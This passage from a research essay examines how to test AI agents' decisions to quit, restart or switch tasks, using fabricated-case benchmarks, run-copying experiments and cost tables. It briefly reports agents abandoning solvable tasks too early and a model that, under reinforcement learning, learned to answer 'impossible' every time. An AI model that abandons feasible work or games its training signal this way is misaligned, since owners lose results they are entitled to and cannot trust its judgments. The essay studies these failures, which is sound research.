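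This matters most for the warehouse task, which produced 545 of the 562 false aborts. The published false-abort rate for GPT-5.2 on that task is 13.8% (176 of 1,279 answers). But half of the runs were failures by design, so the rate among answers from successful runs must be about 28%. If each run had ten answers, as the totals imply, the rule would have ended at least 18 of the 64 successful runs.

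The warehouse labels are also artificial, because the researchers drew a cash target and budgets at random after each run finished and counted the run as a success if it met them. The results on SWE-bench are more encouraging. None of the five models produced a false abort in 512 answers, and the rule still saved between 7% and 51% of the tokens on failed runs.

Fine-tuning on 794 examples with correct answers raised a small model's accuracy at recognising hopeless Sokoban positions from 25.5% to about 90%. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored low at first partly because it often ignored the required format. Estimating the remaining effort was harder. The true figure fell within the model's bounds 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without the examples taught the model to answer "impossible" every time. The skill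 also transferred poorly. On a different task, models earned only 17–36% of the reward they had earned on the task they trained on.

A more basic weakness is that each label depends on a single outcome. If a run eventually fails, "impossible" counts as the correct answer at turn five, even if the run still had a 40% chance of success at that point.

### Copying a run at the decision point

The direct test is to copy an agent's files and history when it is deciding whether to quit, let some copies continue, restart or redirect others, and compare the average outcomes. Each copy should get the same remaining budget.

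Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared V, a coding agent's chance of success if it continues, with R, the chance that a fresh run succeeds in the steps that remain. They ran the open model Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 SWE-bench tasks, with a limit of 100 steps. From the tasks it solved between two and six times, they took 47 failed runs and launched copies from many points in each. They estimated V at step t as the share of copies launched from that step that succeeded.

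In 30 of the runs, R exceeded V by at least 10 percentage points at some step, the seventh on average. Restarting the agent at that step succeeded in 39% of 240 attempts, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The agents had therefore stayed too long, although almost nothing had visibly gone wrong by then. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop in V came at or before the agent's first change to the code.

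Having a model read the log and mark where the run went wrong does not measure where the chance of success dropped, though it would take far less compute than launching copies of the run. Four OpenAI models marked the first mistake in each failed run. Shen and colleagues then launched copies from just before and just after 95 of the marked steps, and found that the chance of success had not dropped at 64 of them. Two of the four models also found a mistake in eight out of ten successful runs.

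Running enough copies is expensive. Each failed run required 331 on average, and in simulations even that number was enough to identify the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time, partly because the chance of success fell gradually in most runs. Comparing two options at one decision point is simpler, but researchers need about 200 copies of each option to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 26% and 39%, which would cost $40,000 at $100 a copy.

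For the same money, researchers could take 200 decision points and run one copy of each option at every point. This would show whether a stopping rule helps on average, which is usually what an owner wants to know, but not whether any single decision was right. Individual pairs are unreliable. *RippleCP* (2026) compared matched copies of coding agents and found that the difference sometimes changed sign on repetition. The decision points should be a random sample. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) shows that researchers can recover the average difference between two choices from a random subset of decisions if they record the probability of selecting each decision.

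Choosing restart points because the estimates favour restarting makes restarts look better than they are. Shen and colleagues predicted that 45% of their restarts would succeed, but only 39% did, though the gap could be due to chance. They also copied only failed runs, so their results show how much is lost by quitting late but not how many good runs a quitting rule would end.

Copying the agent's state faithfully is also difficult. Shen and colleagues rebuilt each state by repeating the agent's commands, but 24 of 94 runs did not repeat exactly. *RippleCP* instead saves the state directly and reports an average of about four seconds to save a copy and ten to restore it, but it does not preserve running processes. *SPROUT* (2026) avoids that problem by forbidding background processes and saving only after every command in a turn has finished. A research agent often has a training job running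 for hours, so a harness would have to copy the agent's state between jobs.

An agent's own decision to quit also complicates the measurement. If a harness ends a run, researchers can simply let it continue, but an agent that has quit must be told to continue, and that instruction may change how it works. Researchers could instead give the files to a fresh agent, but this would show whether the project was still promising for a new agent, not for the one that quit. Either way, all copies should get the same information about the earlier failures, as *AgentRewind* ensured when it compared continuing with rewinding.

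### Tasks with a known answer

Researchers can avoid most of the copying by building tasks they already know to be possible or impossible. For *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) started with solvable tasks and recorded which tools several models used to complete them. They then removed the tools that every successful run had used, producing 1,036 supposedly impossible tasks. Nine models had to judge before starting whether they could do each task. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead on 23.5% of them, and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. When one model made a plan and another carried it out, the rate fell as low as 2.6%.

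A model that always stopped would score a perfect 0% on this measure, so results on the solvable version of each task have to count as well. Human reviewers found that about 5% of a sample of the supposedly impossible tasks could still be done with the remaining tools, and models sometimes gave the correct answer without any tools, probably because they had memorised it. It is unclear how often this happened, because the published counts of impossible tasks that each model completed correctly are identical to the counts of tasks on which it failed to stop. Either every failure to stop led to a correct answer, or one set of counts is mislabelled.

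Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, ran a version closer to research. They asked GPT-5.2-Codex a yes-or-no question about each of 11 real datasets, 100 times on the original data and 100 times on copies with each column shuffled separately. Shuffling destroys any relationship between the columns, so the right conclusion on a copy is no effect. On one dataset, the agent leaned towards yes on the original, but its answers overlapped too much with those on the shuffled data to count as evidence.

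The correct answer is known only for the shuffled copies, because a real dataset may contain no effect. An agent might also recognise a shuffled copy by noticing that columns that are normally related no longer are. In a separate test, Rewolinski and colleagues planted a signal that explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation in the outcome. This is a better test of when agents quit, because a 1% signal is real but may be too weak to find within the budget.

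Such pairs test the agent's verdict but not when the agent reached it. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) comes closer to measuring timing. It starts agents partway through a task, with the work either complete or missing something they could still supply. When the work was incomplete, an ordinary controller stopped too soon in 40 of 66 runs, while one that had to support its decision to stop with evidence never did. The study separately counts how often controllers continue needlessly when the work is complete, so a controller cannot do well on every measure just by stopping later.

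Rediscovery tasks, like those Du and Chung gave Station, use a real research question whose answer has already been published. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) contains 30 such tasks about the behaviour of language models. The best agents scored below 50 out of 100 at recovering the published findings, and results varied widely between runs of the same agent. That variation makes it hard to tell whether any one run did well because the agent quit failing lines of inquiry at the right time.

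Rediscovery tasks are realistic, but the model may remember the original paper. The tasks also come mostly from published successes, so there is nearly always something to find, which favors agents that never quit. An agent may lose points for a correct finding that the original researchers missed. These tasks can therefore show that an agent dropped a good idea too early, but they are a poor test of whether it would leave a hopeless one in time.

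### What a false abort costs

Once researchers know which runs would have succeeded, they can calculate the loss from each kind of error. Suppose 40 of 100 runs would succeed, finishing a run takes 50 units of resources, and a success is worth 200 units. Two stopping rules each end some of the runs early.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Doomed runs ended | 50 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| Good runs ended | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
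| Cost saved | 58 × 50 = 2,900 | 75 × 50 = 3,750 |
| Value lost | 8 × 200 = 1,600 | 20 × 200 = 4,000 |
| Net result | +1,300 | −250 |

The owner would do better without rule B, even though it ends more of the runs that would have failed and saves more money than rule A. Ending a run pays only if its chance of success is below 50/200, or 25%. Of the runs that rule B ends, 27% would have succeeded, compared with 14% for rule A.

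The result also depends on what the owner does with the savings. If each 50 saved pays for another run with the same 40% chance of success, that run is worth 30 on average after costs. Rule A's net gain then rises to 3,040, and rule B's loss becomes a gain of 2,000.

Even 100 complete runs give only a rough estimate. With 8 successes among 58 ended runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of successes is about 7% to 25%, which barely excludes a net loss. For rule B the interval is 18% to 38%, so that rule might still produce a net gain. A test that reports only tokens saved would not measure this share.

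Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, compare rules more fairly by fixing the share of would-be successful runs that each rule may stop. With that share capped at 5%, their monitor saved 20.4% of all tokens used by Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%, so more than half of the saving was possible without judging the work. Any test of timing needs a step-count baseline like this one, for the same reason that Zhang and colleagues' Δ compares decisions at the same step.

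A false abort also matters less if the agent gets another attempt. With the limit at 25%, Wang and colleagues restarted the stopped runs. The success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8% when the new run could reuse the old one's code changes, but only to 66.8% when it started with nothing.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a formula for such cases. If a share p of runs would fail without intervention, and the intervention rescues a share r of those but ruins a share d of the successful ones, then:

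change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Their own interventions undid the agent's last action or warned it that it was likely to fail. The model that triggered them separated failing from successful runs very well (0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet on one set of questions, the interventions cut an agent's success rate from 64% to 38% because they disrupted work that was going well. On a household simulation where the agent failed 89% of the time, r was estimated at 12% and d at 56% in a 50-task pilot. With these values, the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points, and the full test found a gain of 2.8 with the warning. Predicting failure accurately is therefore not enough to justify intervening, but a small pilot can show whether intervening is likely to help.

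### A test for research agents

Some benchmarks from 2026 already measure part of what a test of when research agents quit would need. *FML-bench* (2026) records how agents explore, what they spend and their final scores on 18 machine-learning tasks. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco et al., 2026) deducts points when an agent rejects sound data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* lists premature termination as a type of failure. In its example, an agent wrote down a hypothesis, announced that it was ready for the next instruction and stopped after about 65 seconds. The agent scored zero, but it had paused and had not judged the project hopeless. No published benchmark appears to score redesigning, switching and quitting separately.

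A test that does so could use small projects in four versions, each of which opens with the same three failed experiments.

| What the researchers have planted | Best decision | Errors to count |
|---|---|---|
| The approach works at a setting the agent has not tried | Continue | Dropping the approach |
| The approach works, but a fault in the test hides it | Redesign | Trying more settings, or switching |
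| The approach cannot work, but another one can | Switch | Staying with the approach, or ending the project |
| Nothing works within the budget | Quit | Using up the budget, or claiming success |

The agent cannot tell some of the versions apart until it runs a control test with a known effect, so it would be unfair to judge a decision it makes before then by the planted answer. Because the researchers choose how common each version is, they can calculate which decision has the highest expected value given the evidence the agent has seen. The agent's score would be the difference between that value and the expected value of the decision it made.

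Each project should be run at several budgets, because the best decision depends on how much of the budget remains. If a rival approach needs 30 units to produce anything, switching to it can be right with 50 units left, while quitting can be right with 20. An agent that always leaves after the same number of failures would do badly at some budgets. Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, already test search agents at four budget levels, with hard limits on both tool calls and tokens.

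The agent should also be able to report that the question remains open, an option that Kirgis and colleagues did not offer in their shadow evaluations. An open verdict would bring no reward and no penalty beyond what the agent has spent, while a sound negative report should bring a larger reward. To check whether a negative report is sound, the researchers can run the agent's own tests on a version of the project in which the effect is present. If the tests find the effect there, their failure to find it in the agent's version is evidence that it is absent. If they miss it, the agent gets no reward for the report, even if its conclusion is true.

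With 50 projects, four versions, three budgets and two runs of each combination, the test would take 1,200 runs and cost $6,000 at $5 a run. Each version would get 300 runs, enough to estimate an error rate to within about six percentage points, though the margin would be somewhat wider because runs on the same project resemble each other. The researchers could also make four copies of the agent at each of 200 randomly chosen decision points and force each copy to take a different one of the four actions. That would add at most $4,000 and check whether the calculated best decisions lead to better results for that agent.

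An owner could test whether good timing on small projects carries over to long ones by resuming a random fifth of the long projects that agents end and recording how many succeed. This will take many projects, because even if none of the first ten resumed succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.
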